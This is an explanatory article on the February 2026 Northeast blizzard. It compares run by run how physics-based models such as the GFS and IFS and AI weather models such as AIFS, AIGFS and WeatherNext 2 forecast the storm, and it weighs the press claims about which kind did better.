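# AI and conventional weather models in the February 2026 Northeast blizzard

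## The storm and the forecasting models involved

From 22 to 24 February 2026, a blizzard struck the northeastern United States. It left one to two feet of snow over much of the coastal corridor from Philadelphia to Boston and about three feet in parts of southeastern New England, and it was New York City's biggest snowstorm in a decade. Forecasters had both physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion step by step, and AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change. Neither kind was consistently better in the days before the storm. One American physics-based model consistently predicted a major storm while the AI models were less certain, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026). However, *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard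 of 2026* (2026), a review by the weather site The Eyewall, found that the leading European physics-based model predicted far too little precipitation and did somewhat worse than its own AI counterpart.

### The storm

A nor'easter is a storm that forms along the East Coast of North America and is named for its northeasterly winds. According to *What Is a Nor'easter?*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), such storms begin within 100 miles of the coast between Georgia and New Jersey. The polar jet stream, a band of fast wind several miles up, carries cold air out of Canada towards an ocean that the Gulf Stream keeps warm, and a centre of low pressure forms where the cold air meets the warm water. Air flows in towards the low and rises, and its moisture condenses into cloud and snow. Condensation releases heat, which helps the pressure fall further.

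The February storm grew out of a Pacific disturbance that reached California around 19 February and then crossed the continent. Early on 22 February, a new low formed off North Carolina. Surface charts in the University of Maryland's *Blizzard Slames Northeast, Smashes Records* put its central pressure at 1007 hectopascals (hPa, the same unit as millibars; the sea-level average is about 1013) at 12:00 UTC (7 a.m. in New York) that day. Twenty-four hours later, it was 966 hPa. Meteorologists call a storm a "bomb cyclone" when its pressure drops by roughly 24 hPa in a day, and this one dropped by 41. The centre passed 100 to 200 miles south of the New England coast, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Storm Summary Number 3 for Late February Nor'easter* (2026).

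Central Park recorded 19.7 inches of snow, its ninth-largest storm total on record, according to ABC7 New York's *More snow on way as blizzard clean-up begins in NYC, Tri-State* (2026). Much of Long Island had more. The Weather Prediction Center listed 31 inches at Central Islip, and the same depth at Berkley and Somerset in Massachusetts. Boston had 17.1 inches and Philadelphia 14, according to *Blizzard of 2026*, a summary by CIRA, a satellite research institute at Colorado State University. The highest total was 37.9 inches at the official station in Providence, Rhode Island, which broke the 1978 record of 28.6. It is also a state record, but remains preliminary until officials examine how the observers took the measurement.

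The US National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement* (2026) defines a blizzard as three hours or more of sustained winds or frequent gusts of at least 35 mph, with falling or blowing snow that often cuts visibility below a quarter of a mile. All five boroughs of New York City met this definition on 23 February. The storm killed 30 people and, according to Claims Journal's *AccuWeather Says Blizzard Caused Up to $38B in Estimated Damage, Economic Loss* (2026), cut power to more than 600,000 homes and businesses. Its cost is much less certain. AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, estimated up to $38 billion in damage and economic loss, while another estimate put the damage at about $500 million. A month earlier, a climate-impact scientist had told Fortune (2026) that AccuWeather was an outlier among experts who estimate such costs.

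### Why such storms are hard to forecast

Hurricanes form at sea and usually take days to reach land, so forecasters can track them as they approach. Nor'easters often form and strike within 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg story republished in full by Carrier Management (2026). Three or four days before this blizzard, there was no coastal storm to observe. Forecasters had to predict where pulses of cold air and moisture, still far from the East Coast, would arrive and how they would interact with a disturbance in the jet stream.

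A forecast also had to get the storm's track right to within a small distance. The worst weather in a nor'easter tends to fall west of the track, within about 150 to 300 miles of it, according to Penn State's *Arctic Cold Fronts, Gulf Stream, & Nor'easters*. The big cities lie in a line roughly parallel to the usual path, so a storm that runs a little farther out to sea can drop its heaviest snow on the ocean. WindBorne's *Forecasting Northeast's Strongest Blizzard in a Decade* (2026) estimated that a shift of 50 to 100 miles in this storm's track was the difference between two feet of snow and flurries in those cities. WindBorne sells forecasts from its own AI model, so it has a stake in how the models rank but little in this estimate.

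Even a perfect forecast of a nor'easter's track doesn't settle how much snow each place will get, because the heaviest snow falls in narrow bands that may stall or pivot over one area and miss the next. By mid-afternoon on 23 February, preliminary totals were 27.1 inches at Newark's airport, 19.1 in Central Park and 15.1 at LaGuardia, three places less than 20 miles apart. A global model with grid cells 10 or 25 kilometres wide is unlikely to predict such local differences, but it can show days ahead whether the region faces a major storm.

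### How a physics-based model makes a forecast

A physics-based model, which meteorologists also call a conventional or numerical model, needs a complete description of the atmosphere before it can calculate a forecast. Observations alone do not provide one, because satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations leave gaps and every instrument has errors. Forecasting centres therefore start with a short forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it with new measurements, a procedure called data assimilation. If the earlier forecast has a pressure of 1004 hPa at a buoy and the buoy measures 1002 hPa, the corrected value falls between the two, nearer to whichever usually has the smaller error. The procedure also adjusts the surrounding points to match. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that serves 35 countries, combines about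 60 million observations with a previous forecast in this way, according to ECMWF (2025). The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid.

From the analysis the model calculates how fast each quantity is changing in each cell. Newton's second law gives the acceleration of the wind; the conservation of mass, energy and water gives the changes in pressure, temperature and humidity. In the simplest form, if *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t* and *F* stands for all the equations together, one step is

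*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *x*(*t*) + Δ*t* · *F*(*x*(*t*)).

The interval Δ*t* is typically a few minutes, so a two-week forecast takes thousands of steps, each computed over millions of cells. Real models use more refined versions of this formula and add approximate rules for anything too small for the grid, such as individual clouds, turbulence near the ground and snowflake growth. These rules are a large source of error in snow forecasts.

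### How an AI weather model makes one

An AI weather model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers tune the weights until the network reproduces past weather, instead of programming in equations of motion. Most such models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere over many decades. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, so the training data incorporate a good deal of conventional forecasting.

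ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System), is a clear example, and Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how it works. The network takes in two states of the atmosphere, the present one and the one six hours before, and puts out the state six hours ahead:

*x*(*t* + 6 h) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − 6 h)).

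ECMWF trained the network in two stages. In the first, it used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022 and adjusted the weights to reduce the error of single six-hour forecasts. In the second, it used its operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 and fed the network's predictions back in as input, so that the prediction for hour 6 was used to predict hour 12, and so on up to 72 hours. This prepares the network for real use, where every forecast beyond six hours depends on earlier forecasts. Training took about three days in total. Both stages minimise an average of squared errors, which affects how the model handles extremes.

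Once trained, AIFS takes very little computing power to run. It produces a ten-day forecast in 40 passes through the network, which take about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. The forecast covers 13 levels of the atmosphere, along with surface quantities that include total precipitation. AIFS predicts snowfall, one of its newer outputs, as a fraction of total precipitation, and keeps that fraction between 0 and 1 so that snowfall cannot exceed total precipitation.

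Most AI models do not replace the analysis, which supplies a forecast's starting state. AIFS starts from the same analysis as ECMWF's physics-based model. GraphCastGFS, a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast network adapted to American data, takes its two starting states from NOAA's analysis. When two models start from the same analysis and disagree about a storm, the cause must be how they carry the atmosphere forward or how finely they represent it, rather than the observations. A comparison between the American physics-based model and the European AI model is harder to interpret because their starting states also differ.

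### Runs, ensembles and liquid equivalent

Forecasters call each forecast from a new analysis a run and name it by the hour of the observations. Most global models have runs at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. The lead time is the interval between the run's hour and the time being forecast. For example, the 12 UTC run on Friday 20 February had a lead time of 72 hours for the storm at 12 UTC on Monday 23 February. Successive runs of the same model can differ considerably, so a claim that a model predicted the storm means little without specifying the run.

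Small errors in the analysis grow as a forecast goes on, and a single forecast does not show how large they have become. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts (called members) for the same period with slightly different starting states, models, or both. If 30 of 50 members give New York more than a foot of snow, the estimated chance is about 60%. When the members differ widely, confidence should be low. The physics-based American ensemble, the GEFS (Global Ensemble Forecast System), has 31 members.

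Global models calculate precipitation as water, and comparisons between them often use the liquid equivalent of snow, which is the depth of water it would leave if it melted. A common rule of thumb is that ten inches of snow melt to one inch of water. At that ratio, two inches of water make 20 inches of snow, roughly what fell in Central Park. But the ratio may be 15 to one for cold, fluffy snow and 7 to one for wet snow, so the same two inches of water could make 30 inches of snow or 14. A model can therefore predict the amount of water correctly and still get the snow depth badly wrong, or the reverse.

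### The models

Accounts of the storm mention five systems most often, and two of them are physics-based. One is the GFS (Global Forecast System), NOAA's main global model. It has cells about 13 kilometres wide in 127 layers and runs four times a day, producing forecasts up to 16 days ahead, according to NOAA's *GFS*. The other is the European model, ECMWF's IFS (Integrated Forecasting System), which Americans often call "the Euro". Its cells are 9 kilometres wide, and many forecasters regard it as the best model of its kind.

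ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into regular service on 25 February 2025, almost exactly a year before the blizzard. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF estimates that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one, but AIFS has a much coarser grid. When announcing the AIFS ensemble, ECMWF (2025) called the physics-based ensemble indispensable for high-resolution fields. On 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF, new versions of IFS and AIFS replaced the ones used during the storm.

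NOAA launched its AI model, the AIGFS (Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System), in December 2025, about two months before the storm. The agency built it by training GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that a 16-day forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing that the GFS uses. It finishes in about 40 minutes, about four times faster than the GFS. The same launch included a 31-member AI ensemble, the AIGEFS, and a hybrid that combines those members with the 31 of the GEFS.

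Google DeepMind and Google Research released the fifth system, WeatherNext 2, in November 2025. It is designed to produce an ensemble, with random noise in the network's weights making each forecast slightly different. According to Google's *WeatherNext 2*, one forecast takes under a minute on a single TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. Google's technical description lists 64 members on a 25-kilometre grid, with six-hour steps out to 15 days and a starting state from ECMWF. Google released a successor, WeatherNext 3, which also takes in live satellite images, in September 2026, after the blizzard.

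| Model | Kind | Grid spacing | Version at the time of the storm | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS (NOAA) | Physics-based | 13 km | 16, in service since March 2021 | The baseline for AIGFS |
| IFS (ECMWF) | Physics-based | 9 km | Cycle 49r1 | The baseline for AIFS |
| AIFS Single (ECMWF) | AI, one forecast | About 28 km | 1.1, since August 2025 | 10 days in 2.5 minutes on one graphics processor |
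| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | AI, 51 members | About 31 km | 1, since July 2025 | About 1/1,000 of the energy of the physics-based system |
| AIGFS (NOAA) | AI, one forecast | About 28 km | 1.0, since December 2025 | 0.3% of the GFS's computing for 16 days |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google) | AI, 64 members | About 25 km | Released November 2025 | Under a minute per forecast on one TPU |

### What the agencies had said about accuracy

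Both agencies had presented their AI models as better on average than the physics-based ones. In NOAA's launch announcement, which insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reproduced almost in full, the agency's administrator, Neil Jacobs, cited "improved accuracy for large-scale weather and tropical tracks". According to the announcement, AIGFS had more skill than the GFS in forecasting many large-scale features, and much smaller errors in tropical cyclone tracks at longer lead times.

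NOAA acknowledged that the first version of its AI model did worse than the GFS on the intensity of tropical cyclones, although NOAA's *Change Log* describes the same version as comparable to the GFS on intensity after two changes to its training. The claims for the AI ensemble are also somewhat inconsistent. In the announcement, NOAA wrote that the ensemble extends useful skill by 18 to 24 hours over the GEFS, but a few paragraphs later called the two comparable. Wang and colleagues also described them as "comparable".

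ECMWF's claims were firmer and rested on a published evaluation. The centre announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures. Moldovan and colleagues tested AIFS on all of 2023 and found its medium-range forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS's over the Northern Hemisphere, so a six-day AIFS forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. For 24-hour precipitation, the advantage was about a day.

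However, a score for a whole year and half the globe mostly reflects ordinary weather. In the same evaluation, AIFS predicted daily precipitation above 10 millimetres markedly less often than it occurred, and its skill at those amounts fell below that of the IFS. This matters for a blizzard because a 20-inch snowfall melts to about 50 millimetres of water.

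## What each model predicted in the week before the storm

The GFS predicted a major coastal storm by Monday 16 February, six days before the snow began in New York. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted one in a run on Tuesday morning, dropped it that night and did not fully restore it until Friday. Early on Thursday, NOAA's AI model, AIGFS, still kept most of the snow offshore, but by Friday morning it predicted a blizzard for New York. The IFS alternated between predicting a miss and a glancing blow for most of the week, and its snow totals stayed low to the end. The British physics-based model predicted the storm on Monday but had dropped it by Thursday, so both physics-based and AI models missed the storm at times during the week.

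### Monday and Tuesday, 16–17 February

The earliest hints came over the previous weekend. Larry Cosgrove recalled in his *WEATHERAmerica Newsletter* (2026) that the GFS and the Canadian model had both suggested a storm near the Virginia Capes, at the mouth of Chesapeake Bay.

The best daily record for New England is a blog on the website of the Blue Hill Observatory, near Boston. Its author, Bob Thompson, is a retired National Weather Service meteorologist, and the posts are not an official product of the observatory. On Monday afternoon, Blue Hill Observatory's *Significant Weather Outlook* (2026) reported that the GFS and the UK Met Office's model predicted a fairly intense storm, with major snowfall in southern New England the following Sunday night and Monday, which is when the storm came. The Canadian model had a coastal storm arriving a day too early. Thompson thought the models disagreed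 too much for him to give specifics. That afternoon the Weather Prediction Center, in a discussion the University of Maryland later quoted, mentioned only "some potential" for a coastal low.

By Tuesday the GFS predicted more than two feet of snow in parts of New Jersey and southeastern Massachusetts, according to Weatherboy's *Forecast Models Suggest Significant Snowstorm for New Jersey & Southeastern New England* (2026). A Connecticut blogger's retrospective, *February 23rd Blizzard* (2026), adds that that day the GFS predicted a 967 hPa low over the "benchmark", a point in the ocean at 40°N 70°W, about 90 miles south of Nantucket. Storms that pass near it often bring heavy snow to southern New England. The actual storm reached 966 hPa on Monday morning. The prediction was remarkably close for one made almost six days ahead, though the blogger wrote after the storm and may have chosen the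 most striking run.

AIFS also predicted the storm on Tuesday. The Eyewall published the map from that morning's run, which shows heavy precipitation along the coast from Sunday afternoon to Monday afternoon. It is less clear whether AIFS had shown the storm earlier, because the earliest available map is from Tuesday and recollections differ. A commenter in Rjay's forum thread *The Allsnow Blizzard of 2026* (2026) remembered strong AIFS runs since late the previous weekend, while the Connecticut blogger remembered AIFS showing less of a storm than the GFS at the start of the week.

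Thompson's Tuesday post in Blue Hill Observatory's *Significant Weather Blog* (2026) confirms that AIFS predicted a strong storm and explains why the IFS did not. The two models differed on how long a ridge of high pressure, several miles up near the border of Ontario and Quebec, would last. In the IFS, the ridge broke down early. The trough to its south, a southward dip in the jet stream, then leaned from north-east to south-west, which produces a weaker surface low that can move out to sea. In AIFS and some of the other models, the ridge lasted longer and the trough leaned from north-west to south-east. This lean, called a negative tilt, tends to produce a deeper low closer to the coast.

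The IFS forecast was changing from run to run even then. Weatherboy reported on Tuesday that earlier runs had shown no such system, but the latest run showed one, with snow in northern New Jersey and New York and rain farther south.

The ensemble built on the GFS, called the GEFS, gave the storm lower odds than the European AI ensemble did. The National Weather Service office at Mount Holly, New Jersey, which covers the Philadelphia area, compared the ensembles in a discussion that Weatherboy quoted on Tuesday. The GEFS gave only a 10–20% chance of four inches of snow or more. If that figure is a simple count, about three to six of its 31 members had that much. The forecasters described the AIFS ensemble, along with the Canadian and the physics-based European ensembles, as "more bullish". The single GFS run that same day had two feet of snow for parts of New Jersey, far more than most of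 its own ensemble had there.

### Wednesday and Thursday, 18–19 February

AIFS stopped showing the storm on Tuesday night. The Eyewall notes that the model's runs improved over the next two days but did not fully recover until Friday. On Wednesday morning, in his next post for the Blue Hill Observatory, Thompson described an overall trend among the models, in both single forecasts and ensembles, towards a storm that stayed some distance offshore. The IFS moved the other way, from a complete miss to a storm close enough to affect parts of southern New England. That afternoon the forecasters in Gray, Maine, wrote in the National Weather Service's *Weather Summary for Maine and New Hampshire* (2026) that the latest guidance favoured the highest amounts staying offshore.

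The models were furthest apart early on Thursday, four days before the storm's peak. Thompson went through the overnight runs one by one in that day's Blue Hill Observatory post:

- The GFS had a major snowstorm for much of southern New England, with a foot of snow as far inland as central Massachusetts.
- The Canadian model had moderate effects in the southeastern third of the region.
- AIFS and AIGFS had moderate snow on Cape Cod and the nearby islands, and possibly in the adjoining part of southeastern Massachusetts.
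- The IFS and the UK model missed southern New England completely.

That morning, the AI models placed the storm too far offshore, but they were more accurate than two of the four physics-based models. Most members of the IFS ensemble took the storm out to sea, although several showed a high-impact storm. The GEFS had more members with moderate or high impacts than the IFS ensemble did, but a number of its members also kept the storm far offshore.

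Thursday's later runs began to move the storm back towards the coast. At 11:08 p.m. the Mount Holly office still described outcomes ranging from an intense low close to the Mid-Atlantic coast to a weaker one well to the southeast, but it noted that the GEFS average had moved closer to land. The forecasters explained that the outcome depended on timing. If one disturbance from the Midwest and another from the West merged in the trough, a process called phasing, they would produce a much stronger storm near the coast.

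In his Friday post for the Blue Hill Observatory, Thompson wrote that better data had probably caused the shift. A strong trough moving south from Alaska had begun to enter North America's weather balloon network, which measures the upper atmosphere far more densely than any network over the Pacific. In his experience, this kind of improvement usually comes by about 72 hours before an event. On Thursday morning, a commenter in Rjay's thread had similarly credited measurements from reconnaissance aircraft.

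Better data would explain why the models changed, but not why they had disagreed. The IFS and AIFS start from the same analysis, so if Thompson was comparing Tuesday runs from the same hour, the difference came from the models themselves. Better data also does not explain why the GFS predicted the storm all along, even when the same trough was still poorly observed.

### Friday 20 February in the Philadelphia–New York corridor

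Run-by-run snowfall amounts for the corridor come from an unofficial source, a college sports forum. An anonymous user, RU848789, read the totals off public model maps and posted them as ranges in BigEastPhil's thread *OT*. The posts are useful mainly because RU848789 wrote them within hours of each run, before anyone knew how much snow would fall.

RU848789 divided the area by highways. Interstate 95 runs through Philadelphia to New York. Three east–west lines cross the region: I-84, about 50 miles north of New York City; I-78, which ends in lower Manhattan; and I-276 and I-195, which together pass just north of Philadelphia. RU848789 later explained in the same thread that the east–west roads are useful dividing lines for storms whose snowfall decreases towards the north.

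The table gives storm totals in inches for the strip along I-95, except where it names another zone. A dash means RU848789 listed no figure for that run.

| Model | Kind | 00 UTC run (7 p.m. Thursday) | 06 UTC run (1 a.m. Friday) | 12 UTC run (7 a.m. Friday) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS, north of I-78 | Physics-based | 6–10 | 12–18 | About 12 near I-84, more to the south |
| GFS, between I-78 and I-276/195 | Physics-based | 10–15 | 18–26 | Rising to 24 near I-276/195 |
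| GFS, south of I-276/195 | Physics-based | 15–25 | 26–35 | 24–30 |
| IFS | Physics-based | 3–6 throughout | 3–5 north of I-276/195, 1–3 south | 4–7 |
| UK Met Office | Physics-based | 2–3 | – | 6–10 |
| ICON (Germany) | Physics-based | 3–6 | 6–12 | 7–10 |
| Canadian | Physics-based | 2–4 | – | 4–6 |
| AIGFS | AI | 4–8 | 8–14 | 15–21 |
| AIFS | AI | 4–6 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
| WeatherNext 2 | AI | 4–6 | – | – |

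In the 00 UTC runs, the GFS predicted by far the most snow. The three AI models predicted about half as much or less, but each predicted at least as much as the IFS along I-95, and more than the UK and Canadian models. The AIGFS forecast then changed faster than any other in the list. The middle of its range rose from 6 inches at 00 UTC to 11 at 06 UTC and 18 at 12 UTC, which matched the GFS. The AIFS forecast did not change until the 12 UTC run. The IFS predicted less snow at 06 UTC, when most of the other models predicted more, and its 12 UTC range was only about an inch higher than its 00 UTC range.

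By Friday noon, NOAA's two models, the conventional GFS and the AI-based AIGFS, predicted far more snow than the others in the table. AIFS was in the same range as the UK and German models. The GFS and AIGFS both start from NOAA's analysis, which may partly explain why their forecasts were similar. It can't be the full explanation, because their forecasts twelve hours earlier also started from a shared analysis and were far apart.

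Other records broadly agree. The Eyewall's archived maps compare Friday morning's runs of the GFS, the IFS and their AI counterparts. The GFS predicted somewhat too much precipitation and the IFS far too little. Each AI model's forecast resembled that of its physics-based counterpart, though AIFS was a little wetter than the IFS. Thompson wrote on Friday afternoon that the other models had shifted the storm's track "rather dramatically" westward within 24 hours, towards the GFS. Climate Impact Company, a private forecasting firm, compared the models the same day in *SUN/MON Northeast Coastal Storm Could Produce Blizzard Conditions* (2026). NOAA's blend of many models predicted 6 to 12 inches for the coastal states, the IFS slightly less and the GFS much more. The firm also reported that the GFS predicted a central pressure of 958 hPa southeast of Nantucket on Monday afternoon, while the IFS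 predicted about 972 hPa.

The split also appears in the National Weather Service's *Wintry Mix This Morning & Weekend Storm* (2026), a briefing that the Mount Holly office issued at 4:45 a.m. on Friday. It described one scenario with a storm close to the coast and another with a storm farther southeast that brought only light snow. These sources confirm the order of the models and which way their forecasts moved, but none gives inches for each model, so they can't show whether a particular range in the table is off by an inch or two.

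### How far off the Friday forecasts were

The ranges can give a rough measure of error. Take the middle of each model's range in the 12 UTC run and subtract the snow that fell. AIGFS had 15 to 21 inches along I-95, so its midpoint is 18. Central Park recorded 19.7 inches, and the model was 1.7 short:

(15 + 21) / 2 − 19.7 = −1.7.

AIFS fell about 11 inches short and the IFS about 14. RU848789 gave the GFS amounts at I-84 and at I-276/195, and Central Park lies roughly halfway between those lines. If the amount rose evenly from 12 to 24 inches between them, the GFS predicted about 18 inches there, much the same as AIGFS.

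However, the result depends heavily on the station. Philadelphia also lies on I-95, and it officially received 14 inches, according to 6abc's *Winter storm slams Philadelphia region with heavy snowfall* (2026). The same calculation there, with the GFS's own figure of 22 inches for the city, gives a different order:

| Model, 12 UTC run of 20 February | Forecast used (inches) | Error at Central Park (19.7 fell) | Error at Philadelphia (14 fell) |
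|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | About 18 in New York, 22 in Philadelphia | About −2 | +8 |
| AIGFS | 18 | −1.7 | +4 |
| AIFS | 8.5 | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| IFS | 5.5 | −14.2 | −8.5 |

In New York, the GFS and AIGFS were close and the European models were far too low. In Philadelphia, the GFS was too high by almost as much as the IFS was too low, and AIFS had a smaller error than the GFS. AIGFS had the smallest error, or tied for it, in both cities. However, a single range for a strip of highway about 90 miles long cannot match both 14 inches of snow at one end and 19.7 at the other.

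Part of each error in the table may also come from converting water to snow depth. If the AIFS map assumed ten inches of snow to one of water, its 8.5 inches of snow came from 0.85 inches of water. At a ratio of 15 to one, the same water would make nearly 13 inches of snow, and the shortfall at Central Park would drop from 11 inches to 7.

The choice of run matters as much as the choice of station. In the 00 UTC run, twelve hours earlier, every model predicted far too little snow for Central Park. The GFS predicted 6 to 10 inches in its northern zone, and the midpoint of that range was about 12 inches too low. AIGFS was about 14 inches too low, and AIFS, WeatherNext 2 and the IFS were all about 15 inches too low. The GFS was only two or three inches closer than the AI models in New York City, and the large amounts that made it stand out were farther south.

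### Saturday and Sunday, 21–22 February

By Saturday morning, the models had largely come to agree on the forecast for southern New England. Thompson wrote for the Blue Hill Observatory that the global and regional models were now "reasonably in synch", and that most of them predicted an intense low would pass close to the benchmark or a little inside it.

Around Philadelphia, the IFS still differed from the other models. Amateur forecasters in Mikeymac5306's *Blizzard of 2026 Storm Thread/OBS* (2026) described its overnight runs as the easternmost and least snowy of all. The NAM, an American regional physics-based model with a shorter range, was at the other extreme. One forecaster pointed out that the IFS now nearly matched the others in the upper atmosphere, where its low passed perhaps 20 to 25 miles farther east. The same commenter estimated that this small gap could mean 6–8 inches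 of snow instead of 12–16 for the Lehigh Valley, northwest of Philadelphia. The IFS had the right storm by then but put the western edge of its snow in the wrong place, which would explain how Thompson could see agreement while people a few hundred miles away saw an outlier.

Archived maps from Saturday's 12 UTC runs show the same thing. In the University of Maryland's *Weekend Update* (2026), students compared the GFS, IFS and Canadian models for the area around College Park, Maryland. The GFS had the low closest to the coast, with the earliest and heaviest snow. The IFS and the Canadian model had it farther out, with rain before the snow.

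Some press accounts lagged behind the models. On Saturday afternoon, the Washington Examiner's *East Coast braces for blizzard conditions this weekend* (2026) reported that the European model, the IFS, predicted a much weaker storm that would move out to sea. That fits Thursday's IFS runs better than Saturday's. However, the IFS still forecast too little precipitation, even in a run The Eyewall checked only six hours ahead.

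In his last post on the storm for the Blue Hill Observatory, Thompson reported that by Sunday morning the models agreed on an intense low passing near the benchmark or slightly inside it. Snow reached New York that day.

### Whether the GFS was consistent

Bloomberg Government reported that the GFS had "consistently predicted a major hit". Thompson called the GFS "amazingly consistent" on Friday, but he was referring only to its past several runs. The Connecticut blogger recalled that every model flipped except the GFS, which kept a strong storm near the coast and moved it slightly east in its last few runs.

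Its snow totals were much less steady. In an argument with another forum user, RU848789 listed what six successive GFS runs had for Philadelphia:

| GFS run | Snow forecast for Philadelphia (inches) | Difference from the 14 inches that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February, 06 UTC | 24.9 | +10.9 |
| 19 February, 12 UTC | 18 | +4 |
| 19 February, 18 UTC | 18 | +4 |
| 20 February, 00 UTC | 12 | −2 |
| 20 February, 06 UTC | 30 | +16 |
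| 20 February, 12 UTC | 22 | +8 |

The average of the six is 20.8 inches, nearly 7 too high, and the total changed by about 8 inches from one run to the next. The argument was about the largest jump, from 12 inches to 30 between runs six hours apart. On Friday morning the other user complained, correctly, that the GFS had cut its forecast from two feet to one, and RU848789 replied, also correctly, that the latest run had about 30 inches.

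The figures are approximate. For the 00 UTC run on Friday, RU848789's list of zones has 15 to 25 inches south of I-276/195, where Philadelphia lies, but the later list has 12 inches for the city. The difference may come from a sharp change in snowfall near the zone's edge or from a misreading of the map. If the true number was 15, the largest jump was 15 inches instead of 18, which is still more than the city's actual snowfall.

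AIFS changed less in absolute terms. The middle of its range for I-95 was 5 inches in two successive runs on Friday and 8.5 in the next. But this consistency was of little use because the totals were too low. The GFS's totals varied widely but still correctly indicated heavy snow, since all six runs gave Philadelphia at least a foot.

The claim that the GFS was consistent is weakest for Wednesday 18 February. Thompson wrote that morning that the models other than the IFS were trending farther offshore, and he did not make an exception for the GFS. The GFS may have still predicted a major storm but moved it somewhat out to sea, as the Connecticut blogger's account suggests, though there are no run-by-run totals for that day to confirm this. By early Thursday, it predicted a foot of snow in central Massachusetts.

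The GFS consistently predicted the same kind of storm, at least from Thursday and probably from Monday, but its snow totals for a given city varied between runs. A forecaster who trusted it could have told Philadelphia on Thursday to prepare for a major snowstorm, but would have had no good basis for choosing between one foot and two. Early on Saturday, the National Weather Service forecast 10 to 16 inches for the city in a warning that Mikeymac5306 posted. The final total fell within that range, which was below the totals in five of those six GFS runs.

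## How the models compared once the storm had passed

During the storm, a blogger declared that AI had won, and the day after the storm's peak Bloomberg reported that AI had lost, but they were comparing different models. Among the single forecasts, the GFS gave the steadiest early warning, but ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, did better than its physics-based model, IFS. The ensembles rank in a different order, which changes between forecasts made six days ahead and those made four days ahead.

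### The press verdict

The Bloomberg Government article, by Lauren Rosenthal, came out shortly after noon in New York on 24 February. The full text, which Claims Journal reprinted as *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard*, supports a narrower claim than either headline. Both headlines refer to "traditional models", but Rosenthal credited only the GFS, writing that it "stood alone in predicting massive impacts". If so, the other physics-based models had missed the heavy snow as well.

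Rosenthal judged the GFS on how early and consistently it signalled a major storm, and on whether New York City then had one. It did well on both. Scientists also told her that it had overstated the threat in parts of the Mid-Atlantic and was slightly off on how long the storm would last. Its Friday morning total for Philadelphia supports the first criticism.

The article has much less detail on the AI models. Rosenthal wrote that they "weren't so certain" but did not name them or give amounts or lead times. Bob Oravec, a senior branch forecaster at the Weather Prediction Center, told her that AI had not made such storms much easier to forecast so far and that no model was perfect yet.

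A forecast can be less certain without being less accurate. A good forecast should be uncertain six days before a storm that has not yet formed, and the GFS's own ensemble was very uncertain at that point.

The GFS came closest to standing alone on Wednesday night and Thursday. The UK Met Office's model had also forecast the storm on Monday 16 February, and *February 23rd Blizzard*, a Connecticut blogger's later account, says the German model, ICON, showed signs of a blizzard at about the same time. By Friday morning NOAA's AI model, AIGFS, forecast as much snow for New York as the GFS did.

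Other outlets then widened the claim. Yale Environment 360's *A.I. Weather Models Fell Short in Predicting Northeastern Blizzard* cited Bloomberg's report and presented the storm as an example of a general weakness in AI models, which learn from past weather and so may fail on storms with little precedent. But the same article ranks the blizzard as only the ninth biggest snowstorm to hit Manhattan.

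Bigger snowstorms hit much of the corridor between 1979 and 2022, the period covered by AIFS's training data. According to The Eyewall, New York's record snowstorm came in 2016, Boston's in 2003, Hartford's in 2011 and Bridgeport's in 2013, while the records from Philadelphia to Newark date from 1996. Providence is the exception, since the 2026 storm beat its old record by more than nine inches. A lack of precedent might explain a bad forecast for Rhode Island, but it is a weak explanation for a bad forecast for New York, the city on which the press based its verdict.

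In *AI and weather forecasts*, a short April piece for the local public radio station WAMC, Simon (2026) called the blizzard a "gray swan", meaning a damaging event that people can foresee but assume to be unlikely. Simon's account closely follows Yale Environment 360's and adds no new comparison of the models. Both pieces also say that AI models produce more detailed forecasts than conventional ones. In this storm, however, the AI model AIFS had a coarser grid than the conventional IFS, with cells about three times as wide. The three accounts therefore provide only one piece of evidence about the storm, Bloomberg's, which contains no measurements of how the AI models performed.

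### Precipitation in Friday's runs

The Eyewall published a more careful comparison on the same day as Bloomberg. It mapped the precipitation that Friday morning's runs of the GFS, the IFS and their AI counterparts predicted from 1 p.m. on Sunday to 1 p.m. on Monday, New York time. It chose this window to exclude other precipitation that had fallen on Friday. It then compared the four maps with a NOAA estimate, based largely on radar, of what fell.

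This method has two advantages over comparing snow depths. It compares all four models over the same hours, using runs from about the same time. The maps also show amounts of liquid water, so the result does not depend on a guess about how many inches of snow each inch of water would make.

The GFS was somewhat too wet overall, but it correctly placed the larger amounts in Delaware, on Long Island and in southeastern New England. The IFS was much too dry. Each AI model resembled its own centre's physics-based model, though AIFS did somewhat better than the IFS. The Eyewall called the result a "general GFS victory" but said it was hard to say who had won. It found the AI models' performance encouraging but did not count the storm as a win for AI.

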